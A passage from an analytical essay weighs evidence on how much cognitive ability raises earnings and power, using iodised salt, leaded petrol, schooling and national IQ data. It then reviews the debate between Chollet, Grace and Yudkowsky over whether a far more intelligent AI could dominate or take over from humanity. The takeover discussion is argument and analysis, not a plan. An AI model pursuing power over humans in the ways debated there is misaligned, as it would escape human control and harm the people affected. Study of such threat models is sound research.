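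The link between ability and success also weakened in two Nordic countries. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (2024) used data on half a million Finnish men and found that the value of cognitive skills in the labour market fell between 2001 and 2015. This may be because ability had become less scarce, or because employers wanted other traits, since the value of extraversion rose over the same period. In Norway, the correlation between test scores and years of education fell from above 0.63 for men born around 1950 to below 0.50 for those born after 1980, according to *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts*.

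Changes in family background can account for 64% of the rise in the Finnish cognitive scores, mostly because later recruits had better-educated parents. This makes it less likely that the rise came only from familiarity with tests, since better-educated parents probably do help their children to think. But parents can also pass on test-taking skills, and the 64% estimate depends on the assumption that the differences between families in 1962 reflect the effect of education itself. The rise ended with men born in the 1970s, as it did in Norway and Denmark.

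### Iodine in salt

The effects of higher cognitive ability are easier to identify when an outside cause raises it in some places more than others, as iodine did in the United States. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, and too little of it in the womb permanently harms the brain. The soil and water in some northern states contained little iodine, and many people there had goitre, a swelling of the thyroid. In 1924 the Morton Salt Company began selling iodised salt nationwide, and in less than five years it was available almost everywhere.

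Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, compared military recruits born before and after iodisation, in areas with more and less natural iodine. Recruits who scored well on the army's classification test were more likely to go to the Air Force. Men from deficient areas were more likely to go there if they were born after iodisation. From this the researchers estimated a gain of about 15 IQ points, or one standard deviation, among the most deficient. They inferred the gain from assignments rather than measuring it on an IQ test, so the exact figure is less certain than the direction.

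*When It Rains It Pours* (Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues, 2018) followed the same generation through the censuses of 1950 to 1980. It compared people born from 1920 to 1923 with those born later, up to 1931, across states with different rates of goitre. Iodisation raised income by 11% on average. Most of the gain went to women, whose incomes rose by 15% and who became slightly more likely to work. Among men with jobs, income rose by only about 1%. Schooling rose by about two weeks.

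The gain for men looks small compared with the 20% higher labour income associated with each SD of ability in Sweden. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 15-point estimate applies only to the most deficient people. Still, these results give little support to the idea that a large gain in ability must bring a man much higher pay. Ability may not fully explain the results for women, because iodine deficiency also causes tiredness, and better health could have helped them to work. Neither study measured working memory.

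Some of the benefits were probably positional. The affected women married men with more education and higher incomes, and those men were then unavailable to other women. But the method can't detect benefits that the whole country shared. It compares changes in deficient states with changes elsewhere, so if abler workers in Michigan had made all Americans richer, the comparison would have subtracted that gain.

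### Lead in petrol

Lead harms children's developing brains, so removing it might raise cognitive ability. Sweden cut the maximum amount of lead in petrol by 80% between 1973 and 1981. Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling (2020), in *Understanding How Low Levels of Early Lead Exposure Affect Children's Life Trajectories*, followed 800,000 children who had grown up with different levels of lead exposure. They measured past exposure using samples of moss, which has no roots and so takes up lead only from the air. They compared children born in the same neighbourhood in different years.

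Reducing children's exposure to lead improved their later lives, but apparently not by raising their cognitive ability. The working-paper version of *Early lead exposure and outcomes in adulthood* (Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling, 2017) reports that halving a child's blood lead from 10 to 5 micrograms per decilitre raised the chance of finishing high school by 10% and cut the chance of a conviction for property crime by about 3 percentage points. Below roughly 3 to 5 micrograms, further reductions made much less difference. The men's cognitive scores at enlistment had no clear relation to lead, but their ratings for traits such as perseverance and emotional stability improved as lead fell, in much the same pattern as their later outcomes.

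Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from changes in behaviour, and this finding is not evidence about a larger working memory. Without the enlistment scores, one could easily have concluded that children did better at school after a brain poison was removed because they had become cleverer. The same mistake is possible with iodine, because the studies of Americans' later incomes have no comparable ratings of behaviour.

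The effect on pay is uncertain. The working paper found little sign of higher earnings at ages 29 to 40. It instead estimated a 1.7% gain by multiplying the 17% pay premium for finishing high school by the 10% rise in completion. The published article puts the possible gain at 4%. Pay wouldn't measure the whole benefit, because the fall in crime also helps people whose homes would otherwise have been burgled.

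### Extra years at school

Schooling is the best-supported way to raise test scores. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education adds about one to five IQ points. By comparison, working memory training added less than 1.5 points to reasoning scores on average in the trials.

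Clever children tend to stay at school longer, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob therefore used three kinds of study. Some adjusted for an earlier test score. Others compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling. The rest used changes in the law. In the 1960s, for example, Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, but its municipalities made the change at different times. Brinch and Galloway compared army test scores across municipalities and estimated a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year, or about half an SD for the two years together.

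It is less clear what these points represent. The studies based on starting dates supplied 86 of the 142 estimates, mostly from children of about ten, and 38 of those 86 came from tests of things that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. But the studies of legal changes tested people at an average age of 48, and across all the studies the effects lasted into later life and appeared in fluid as well as learned abilities. Schooling therefore does more than prepare children for their next exam. However, the fluid tests cover memory as well as reasoning and speed, so the combined result doesn't show that working memory improved.

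We can't isolate the value of the extra points from later earnings either, because a year at school also provides knowledge, contacts and perhaps a certificate. A certificate's value depends partly on how many other people have one, since employers can ask for one more qualification if everyone gets one more. But knowledge of engineering or medicine remains useful however many others have it.

### Jones's hive mind

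In *Hive Mind* (2015), the economist Garett Jones argues that the shared gains from ability are far larger than the private ones, and that a nation's average test score matters much more to a person's income than the person's own score does. Within a country, people with higher scores earn moderately more. Between countries, the same difference in average scores goes with an income gap several times as large. If ability mainly helped people get ahead of one another, national averages should matter less than individual scores, because everyone's gains would cancel out.

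Jones suggests that abler neighbours could make a person richer in several ways. The neighbours may save more, which pays for machines that others use, and they may vote for better economic policies. They may also cooperate more, which fits the prisoner's dilemma experiments in which the more intelligent groups came to cooperate almost all the time.

Another of his explanations draws on Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose ten workers each carry out one step in making a product, and a mistake at any step ruins it. If each worker gets their step right 90% of the time, 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the products work. If one worker improves to 99%, the share rises to 38%. If all ten improve, it rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. One worker's improvement adds 3.5 percentage points, while all ten together add 56, about 16 times as much.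 Each worker's skill is therefore worth more when the others have it too, unlike in the contest for the chair, where Anna's gain in pay disappeared when others caught up.

The mechanism is plausible, but the data on nations are bad. Jones relied partly on national IQs that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002. They gave figures for 185 countries but had test results for only 81, and the rest were guesses based on neighbouring countries. Many of the samples were small or unrepresentative. When Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed studies of sub-Saharan Africa in 2010, they found an average IQ of about 82 on British norms, while Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. The problem of measurement invariance is also acute in comparisons between countries, since a test written for children in British schools may measure something else where many children have had little schooling.

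Jones replies that international tests of maths and science, which use much better samples, also correlate closely with national income. This answers some of the criticism of the data, but it doesn't show whether higher scores make countries richer. Rich countries can afford iodised salt and longer schooling, which both raise test scores, and good government could raise both scores and incomes. The steep rise in income with average test scores across countries is therefore weak evidence that raising a country's average ability would make it richer to the same extent, and no evidence about working memory in particular.

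If Jones is even partly right, though, someone who was the only person to have their working memory doubled would miss much of what an improvement across the whole population could bring. Even if that person never made another mistake on the ten-step production line, 61% of the products would still fail because of mistakes at the other nine steps.

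## Whether human differences predict the effects of much higher intelligence

A person with a doubled working memory would be at or beyond the edge of the human range in memory, but well inside it in reasoning. Millions of people already have an IQ of 150, the top of the earlier estimates. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used the same kind of evidence about careers and incomes to predict the effects of minds far outside the human range. Their argument runs like this:

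1. If high intelligence brought power over others, the most intelligent people would dominate everyone else.
2. The most intelligent people do not dominate everyone else.
3. Much larger differences in intelligence work in the same way as the differences between people.
4. So a mind far more intelligent than any human would not dominate humans either.

The claim that the ablest people don't dominate others fits the evidence fairly well. Top earners in the Nordic countries are only about one standard deviation above average in ability, and most American children who tested in the top 1 in 10,000 had no patent by their late thirties. The main dispute is whether this pattern would hold for much larger differences in ability.

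### Chollet on very high IQs

An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which each AI designs a better one. François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued against the idea in a 2017 essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that if the brain alone determined how well people solve problems, those with extremely high IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world. He saw no sign that an IQ of 170 helps. Mind Matters (2018) repeats his examples of the physicist Richard Feynman, whose reported IQ was 126, and James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, whose IQ was 124.

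Like the modest scores of top earners, these two examples are weak evidence, because the most able people are so rare. On a normal curve, about 12,000 people in a world of eight billion would score 170 or more, while about 550 million would score between 120 and 130. Suppose someone with an IQ of 170 were a thousand times as likely as someone with an IQ of 125 to make a discovery as important as Watson's. People scoring in the 120s would still make about 45 of these discoveries for each one made by people scoring 170 or more.

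Chollet thinks intelligence depends on a person's surroundings as much as on the brain. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Modern people do much of their thinking with books, computers and mathematics that others made. He also argued, in a passage that Mind Matters quotes, that no single human brain, out of billions, has designed an intelligence greater than itself. That is true, but nearly all of those people lived before computers existed, so very few had a real chance to do it.

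The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that the people who changed history seldom did it through intelligence alone, but disagreed that this limits what machines could do. He argued that science would advance faster if someone could simulate a larger population of average humans who think faster. On this view, an AI could matter a great deal without having an IQ above 100.

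### Grace on pay, politics and shared knowledge

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made a broader version of the argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which looks for gaps in the case that AI threatens humanity's existence ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). One gap is the assumption that a more intelligent party will win out over one with more money, allies or social standing. She notes that people with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, that elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than the public, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.

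Her pay figures are consistent with the Swedish records. On a salary of $50,000, the slope that Bastani and colleagues found for labour income implies about $22,000 extra for someone with an IQ of 130, two SDs above average. The extra is about $16,000 using the slope among brothers, and about $8,000 using the slope among men with the same education. So $6,000 to $18,500 is a fair range for the effect of ability itself, though a simple comparison of people with IQs of 100 and 130 would probably show a larger gap.

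The Swedish study of politicians also supports her, because it found that they score higher than the people they represent. But a small difference in averages can go with a large difference at the extremes. If politicians averaged half an SD above the public, with the same spread, someone with an IQ of 160 would be about seven times as likely as an average person to be a politician, though still very unlikely to be one.

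Grace's main explanation is that humans owe their power to shared knowledge. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes mostly from the intelligence of the many people who lived between Alice and him. If someone today were twice as clever as anybody else, they would earn more and buy a larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy, but that technology wouldn't be twice as good.

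Her example of what one mind adds to a large project is the Manhattan Project, in which about 100,000 people took several years to build the atomic bomb. It took that long even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person involved. The comparison is somewhat unfair to him, since most of those people built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and thought could not have replaced that work. But this supports her wider point, because many large achievements need a great deal besides thought.

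This explanation doesn't imply that AI will be weak. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. What they could do with these abilities would depend on whether people let them own property, earn wages or hold positions of trust. She concludes that the danger is a reasonable concern, but not that disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

### The best chimpanzee and the Moon

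Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered Chollet almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He mainly objects that humans are too similar to one another to show what a much greater intelligence could do. Nobody has had a brain 100 times larger than normal, or one that ran 10,000 times faster. He argues that the same reasoning would take the failure of the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets as proof that no human can walk on the Moon.

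He also gives a biological reason for thinking that geniuses have much the same mental machinery as everyone else. If a new mental ability depended on ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about 1 person in 1,000 would have all ten, and their children would usually lack some. Natural selection could hardly build up a complex ability that was so rarely inherited whole. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species, and people differ mostly in how well the shared machinery works. A mind with new machinery could be unlike even the most capable human.

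The chimpanzee example is less decisive than it looks, because the ablest person alive 50,000 years ago wouldn't have predicted the Moon landing either, despite having a brain much like ours. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests that humans crossed a qualitative divide, partly because they can accumulate knowledge over generations, and didn't win simply by being smarter. It is an open question whether a similar divide lies between humans and some possible AI. Greater intelligence alone doesn't guarantee one, but a machine might cross one by, for example, copying what it has learned directly into other machines, while every human child has to start again.

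Yudkowsky's better example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Human players had built up their knowledge over many generations, and the program surpassed them in three days without using any of their games. No human, not even von Neumann, could have reinvented Go strategy alone and then beaten the best players. In this case, the abilities of the best humans gave a completely wrong idea of what was possible, and the program didn't need shared human knowledge.

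How far the example extends depends on how closely other problems resemble Go. A program can play millions of games in a few days, and it gets the result of each one as soon as it ends. Even a very clever medical researcher has to wait years to learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks.

Yudkowsky accepts that such bottlenecks exist but thinks they are narrower than Chollet does. He guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, with only ordinary computers for their experiments, progress would speed up about 50-fold. If a share f of the work can't be sped up at all, the total speed-up is

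1 / (f + (1 − f) / 1,000)

This equals 50 only if f is about 0.02, so his guess requires that only about 2% of the time now goes to anything other than thinking. If the share were 20%, progress would speed up only about fivefold. Both sides could settle much of their dispute by measuring how researchers in each field spend their time.

He also cites a chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online with the help of four chess masters. The abilities of many people don't simply add up, so an AI might not need to match the combined brainpower of humanity to beat it at something. But Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, and he could win only because the rules limited each side to one move at a time, whereas a thousand opponents in a war or a market can all act at once.

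### Two curves that fit the same people

Yudkowsky is describing a case of range restriction, since human abilities may lie very close together compared with those of all possible minds. The formula for correcting job-performance studies gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose ability correlates with success at 0.3 among people, and that ability varied ten times as widely in a world with many kinds of minds. If the slope and the spread of everything else stayed the same, the correlation would become

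10 × 0.3 / √(1 + 0.3² × (10² − 1)) ≈ 0.95

If people differed hugely in ability, those differences would decide almost everything, even though luck, family and personality would matter exactly as much as they do now. We therefore can't use the modest correlations in human records to predict how much a huge difference in ability would matter.

The calculation assumes that the other influences on success vary no more than they do among people. Grace's point about money, allies and legal rights is a reason to doubt this. An AI might have none of them, which is a greater disadvantage than almost any person faces. If the other influences also varied ten times as widely, the correlation would stay at 0.3.

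It also assumes that the relation stays a straight line, which human data can't establish. The table shows two imaginary relations between ability and output, in units where an average person produces 100. One follows 100 + 200 × tanh(x/10), where x is ability in SDs above average, and levels off at 300. The other follows 100 + 200 × sinh(x/10) and grows faster and faster.

| Ability in SDs above average | Output if the curve levels off | Output if the curve speeds up |
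|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 139 | 140 |
| 3 | 158 | 161 |
| 4 | 176 | 182 |
| 10 | 252 | 335 |
| 20 | 293 | 825 |
| 40 | 300 | 5,558 |

The two curves differ by less than 2% up to 3 SDs, but at 40 SDs one gives more than 18 times as much output as the other. If the correlation between ability and output were 0.3, a researcher would need precise scores for about half a million people to have a good chance of distinguishing the curves. That is ten times as many people as in the best study of whether ability stops helping above a threshold. If two curves differed only above 4 SDs, studies of people could almost never distinguish them.

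Standard deviations also become a doubtful unit beyond the human range. The highest-ranked of eight billion people would be a little over 6 SDs above average, so no ranking of people can define what 20 SDs means.

The evidence about humans thus supports neither Chollet's conclusion nor the opposite one. Someone who expects a far greater intelligence to take over the world needs other evidence that the advantage from intelligence keeps growing beyond the human range.

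### How wide the human range is

Grace replies to the claim that humans are nearly identical by arguing that, if they were, the gap between poor and excellent human performance should be small compared with the gap between poor human performance and none at all. In chess, she estimates that the best players are about 2,000 Elo points above the worst. By the formula given earlier, the weaker player in such a match would expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. She puts amateurs between 400 and 2,800 points above someone who moves at random, so the human range may be anywhere from several times as wide as the gap below it to somewhat narrower. As she says, the figures come from guesses on a question-and-answer site.

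The history of computer chess also suggests that human ability spans a wide range. By Grace's account, programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and world champion level only in 1997. If human players differed only slightly in ability, programs should have passed from amateur to champion almost at once. AlphaGo Zero's three days of training don't contradict this, because they measure how long one finished design took to learn, and researchers had spent decades arriving at that design.

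Both comparisons concern performance below that of the best humans, so they don't show how far performance could improve beyond that level. Human chess players could vary widely in skill and still all be far from perfect play, and Grace says she doesn't know how far above human level perfect play would be.

A rough estimate from 2026 measures the human range in computing power. AI systems typically go from passing 10% of a test to passing 90% of it when the effective computing power used to train them grows about tenfold ("effective" means that better algorithms count as extra power). Among people, the chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. If the two rises are equivalent, 50 IQ points are worth a tenfold increase in computing power. The 90 points between an IQ of 55 and an IQ of 145, which cover nearly everyone, would be worth

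10^(90/50) ≈ 63 times

as much computing power. This would make the human range surprisingly wide. The exchange rate could easily be anywhere from 25 to 100 points, which gives a range of 8-fold to 4,000-fold. And nobody's brain is 63 times as large as anyone else's, or uses 63 times as much energy, so the figure can't describe brains literally. The similar shape of the two rises may also be partly an accident of how people write tests, since they choose questions that are neither too easy nor too hard.

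If the estimate is roughly right, it weakens both extremes of the argument. A mind with 100 times von Neumann's computing power would be about 100 IQ points above him, an enormous but imaginable lead. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases, which may be physically impossible. But AI's effective computing power has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, AI would cross almost the whole human range in about two years and gain a 100-point lead in two more.

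### Chimpanzees and working memory

Chimpanzees are the nearest thing to a test of what a smaller working memory does to a mind much like ours. For a time, a 2007 study by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa seemed to show that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu had a better memory for numerals than adult humans. Five numerals between 1 and 9 appeared on a touch screen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. Ayumu then touched the squares in numerical order. He got it right about 79% of the time, and none of the nine people tested came close.

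The chimpanzee Ayumu beat people at remembering briefly shown numerals, but he had practised for many sessions and they had not practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice, and their accuracy matched Ayumu's. Collins (2024), in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, reports that Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two university students who did better than Ayumu. Collins wrote the post to correct the claim that chimpanzees have better working memories than humans, which he had spread in 2012. If that claim were true, working memory could hardly explain why humans build cities and chimpanzees don't.

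Two people in each of two experiments is a small sample, but it is enough to show that humans can do the task. Matsuzawa also reported in 2009 that chimpanzees could get eight numerals right about 80% of the time, on a harder task than the one on which Silberberg and Kearns's volunteers matched Ayumu. Still, the original comparison gives no good reason to believe that chimpanzees have better working memories than humans, so it is poor support for the idea that natural selection left humans with less working memory than their relatives.

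Researchers disagree about how large a chimpanzee's working memory is. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) puts it at about two items, give or take one, similar to a human child of four or five. The paper compares this with Miller's estimate of seven for human adults, though Cowan's estimate of four is probably a fairer comparison. In *Chimpanzees working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, published in The Conversation, another group of researchers report that chimpanzees did about as well as seven-year-old children when they had to keep updating what they remembered. The best chimpanzees held at least four items, and one held more than seven.

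If Read and colleagues are right about chimpanzees and Cowan is right about people, humans have roughly twice the working memory of chimpanzees. Read and colleagues think this larger working memory made possible the complex abilities behind human technology and society, such as recursive reasoning, in which one thought contains another ("she thinks that I know"). They also find that stone tools became more complex as the working memory of human ancestors grew. This would be strong evidence that doubling working memory has large effects.

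But brain size, language and many other things also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of working memory. According to European Scientist's *Learning sequential information separates humans from other primates*, the results of a 2023 study of great apes by Johan Lind and colleagues support the idea that humans evolved a special ability to remember and process the order of events, which language and planning both require. Room for four more unordered items would not provide that ability, and Lind's team doesn't think that apes simply have less of what humans have.

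Humans had their present working memory for tens of thousands of years before they had writing. So even if a doubling of working memory made civilization possible, most of the benefits took thousands of generations to arrive. They also went to whole societies, whose members all had the larger working memory and could teach one another. A single ancestor with twice the usual working memory would have had nobody to share recursive reasoning with, and perhaps no great advantage beyond finding food somewhat more easily.

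### Limits to prediction

Some tasks may leave little room for any mind to do much better than people. Nobody can beat a competent human at noughts and crosses, because perfect play always leads to a draw. Grace adds that forks are already about as good as they can be. In contests such as lawsuits, the benefit of greater ability comes mostly from being better than the opponent.

Prediction is the most important case, since making plans depends on it. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* considers the argument that extra intelligence is of limited use in an unpredictable world. Small errors in a forecast grow with time. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, halving the error in today's measurements would extend a useful forecast by only two days. Making the measurements 1,000 times as accurate would extend it by about 20 days,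 because 1,000 is close to ten doublings. Even a far more intelligent forecaster with far better instruments could still be unable to predict next year's weather.

Kaj Sotala accepts that these limits are real but says humans may be nowhere near them. His evidence is a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The tournament scored their forecasts on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is what someone would get by always answering 50%. In the first year, the best volunteers, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had improved to 0.07. On questions with two possible outcomes, someone would score 0.37 by always giving the right outcome a probability of 57%, 0.25 by giving it 65%, and 0.07 by giving it 81%.

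The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days before an event than other volunteers were at 100 days. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects. They did well largely by breaking a question into parts and investigating each one. Ordinary forecasters were therefore far from the limit of possible accuracy, though the superforecasters may have been much closer to it. The accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance three to five years ahead, and Sotala's evidence doesn't show whether a better mind could improve on that.

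Sotala's account also gives working memory a plausible role. Someone who breaks off to research one part of a question can lose track of the rest, and Sotala thinks an AI with several streams of attention could avoid this. A person who could hold eight chunks in working memory might get some of the same benefit, although a written list of the parts would probably provide most of it.

Sotala also reviews research showing that mathematicians, physicists and chess masters become real experts, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists often don't, because they get too little clear feedback or work on things that are too hard to predict. If greater intelligence follows the same pattern, its advantages should appear first in fields like mathematics and Go, and much later, or less, in business and politics. A mind could then be far better than any human at proving theorems but only a somewhat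 better investor or politician.

### AI as a first test

AI has now passed the best humans in parts of mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). The next day, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, came out the same month.

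These results show that a machine can beat all of humanity at something without being far ahead of the best human. As Grace explained in 2022, if several people can solve maths problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve a ten, humanity as a whole can't solve a ten either. The first AI to solve a ten would therefore surpass all of humanity while being only a little better than the best mathematician.

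The economy has changed much less. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range for the past two years. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of American businesses use AI.

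The productivity figures don't yet show that Chollet and Grace are right. Three quarters of businesses don't use AI, and those that do may use it for very little. The figures also cover the months before the November proofs. Those proofs don't show that Yudkowsky is right either, because mathematics gives unusually clear feedback and proving a theorem brings no power over anyone. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI abilities don't fit on a single scale from less to more intelligent, so neither excellence at one type of task nor an obvious blunder shows whether an AI has broad ability.

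Better evidence would come from fields where thinking takes up most of the time and most firms already use the strongest AI systems. If output in those fields stayed flat for years, Chollet's claim that brains aren't the bottleneck would look much stronger, and if it grew severalfold, his claim would look wrong. Even with that growth, the gains might go to the people who own the machines, as Grace expects.
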